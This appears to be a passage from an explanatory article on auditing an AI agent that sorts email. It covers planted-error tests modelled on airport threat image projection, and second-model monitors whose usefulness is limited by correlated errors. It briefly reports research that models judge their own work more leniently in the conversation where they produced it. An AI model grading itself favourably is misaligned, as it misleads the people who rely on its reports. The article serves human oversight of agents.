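Skipping checks is safer with factory goods than with an agent's emails. DLA Troop Support (2020), part of the US military's supply agency, uses a modified skip-lot plan for rations. The plan aims to rely on the contractors' own inspection results and keep government inspections to a minimum. The contractor has therefore still inspected any batch that the government skips, whereas an email that the user skips may not have been checked at all.

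Adaptive rules also make the workload unpredictable. NIST, the US standards institute, mentions this drawback when comparing sampling plans with several rounds of inspection. Going back to the first step could increase her routine checks from ten minutes to 80. If she would abandon the rule in such a week, a fixed sample of 20 is better.

A reviewer may also find no errors because she is careless. If an agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong, a reviewer who catches 97% of errors has a 23% chance of finding none in 30 outputs, while one who catches 33% has a 61% chance. Under the rule, the careless reviewer would soon check less, so the share of errors she catches (d) needs to be measured separately.

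### Planted errors

To measure d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, a colleague or a program can put known errors into some of the outputs and count how many she finds. If she finds 12 of 20, d is about 0.6. Suppose she also finds six real errors in the same outputs. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about ten, and she missed about four.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, and she catches only 40% of real errors, the six she found imply 15 in total. Chance also affects the estimate, because catching 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true d between about 0.36 and 0.81, which would mean seven to 17 real errors.

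Airports have used this method for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

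Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of passing. An earlier study found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this result, from a much larger sample, is useful support for the method.

But screeners found 79% of real items and a larger share of planted images. Planted images may therefore be better for comparing people, or one person over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through. They may be easier to catch partly because some look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes images in which the threat seems to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Screeners in that study considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

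A planted error can look artificial too. If a program changes "Wednesday" to "Tuesday" in one sentence of a summary but leaves "Wednesday" in the next, the contradiction reveals the change. Reusing the agent's past mistakes is more realistic, but the reviewer's collection contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. The best ones to reuse are those she missed and a client later pointed out.

Planted images can also show when attention drops. CASRA's *Newsletter 19* (2018) describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more of them after ten minutes. The reviewer with 40 important emails might do better reading them in two sittings.

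### Limits on planting errors in real mail

An airport screener who finds a planted image has to examine the bag again without it. Tests that plant errors in mail need a similar safeguard for the errors the reviewer misses. The program should plant errors in a copy, keep a list of them, and restore the correct version before the agent files or sends anything. Otherwise, a crash in the test software could leave a wrong payment date in a real calendar. Even with that safeguard, nobody should plant errors in mail that the reviewer may have to act on immediately.

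The reviewer should know that errors are being planted, as the airport's screeners did, but not which outputs contain them. Knowing this may make her more careful than usual, in which case the measured d is too high. Planting also makes errors more common, which helps her detect them but means the result may not apply once the planting stops. When the software indicates that her objection did not concern a planted error, she may wrongly conclude that the email is fine. Buser and colleagues warn of the same mistake with bags.

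An employer who uses the scores to judge people needs a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a usable first indication of who performs better, as long as the images were hard enough. When a score affects someone's job, they recommend a stricter standard, which required between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. The airport planted threats in about 3% of bags. At that rate, someone who reads 60 emails a week would need more than a year to see 100 planted errors. To plant convincing errors, a colleague may also have to read that person's mail, and the correspondents never agreed to let the colleague read it.

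A person working alone can avoid most of these problems by testing herself on last year's mail. A program can make the changes so that she doesn't know where they are, and nothing happens if she misses one.

### A second model as first reader

A second language model can read all 200 emails and flag the ones where it disagrees with the agent. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes, and recent research suggests they often do.

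*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

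When two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree on a multiple-choice question than in free text, because there are only a few wrong answers to pick from. But an email thread can also have an obvious wrong answer. In the invented trip, any model that stops reading too early will answer "Tuesday".

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. Using models from different companies made little difference. In a larger group of leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small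 open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

The next table shows d and f, calculated from these averages, for a second model that is given the same choice as the first and flags any disagreement. The first model is wrong 8% of the time.

| Second model | Errors it flags (d) | Correct choices it flags (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 | 40% | 4% |
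| Small open-weight model, right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07 | 55% | 33% |

The small model flags more of the errors, but mostly because it disagrees with the first model so often. On 200 emails a week, it would raise more than 60 false alarms. A second model that makes different mistakes from the first is a useful check only if it doesn't make too many.

These figures come from a test of judging responses, and sorting mail may be different. The overlap in wrong answers also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) presents four pairs whose scores on a measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. A developer should therefore measure the overlap on the actual task before relying on a second model.

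Other studies are more encouraging. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had AI checkers judge whether an agent had completed tasks on the web. Two older checkers passed between 22% and 60% of the failed attempts, while the researchers' own checker passed 1% in one set of tasks and 8% in another. However, it also rejected nearly a third of the successful attempts. When human reviewers saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers say it found failures the reviewers had missed, though some reviewers may have just deferred to it.

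In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an AI judge passed none of the 60 tasks that people had marked as failures. By the rule of three, it could still pass up to about 5% of such tasks. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was checking smaller models from other developers, whose failures may have been easier to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that AI checkers caught a weaker model's mathematical errors more easily than those of stronger models.

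Asking the agent to check its own work is the weakest option. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helped more when the checker came from a different model family and when its answers were less similar to the first model's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models also tend to judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. The second model should therefore start a new conversation and read the original email, not the agent's summary.

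When the answer is in a database or a file, ordinary software can often check it better than an AI judge can. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenComputer* that programs that inspected an application's actual state agreed with human verdicts more often than an AI judge did. For example, a program can confirm that every email from the bank is in the right folder without interpreting what the emails say.

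For the rest of the mail, a second model can help the user choose which emails to read first. If it has a d of 40% and an f of 4%, and the agent has sorted four of the 200 emails wrongly, the second model would flag nine or ten emails, of which one or two would contain errors. Reading those is a far better use of five minutes than reading ten random emails, which would contain 0.2 errors on average. But two or three errors would remain among the 190 or so emails it didn't flag, an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 2%. She should still take her random sample from those emails, because the second model's flags won't lead her to open them.
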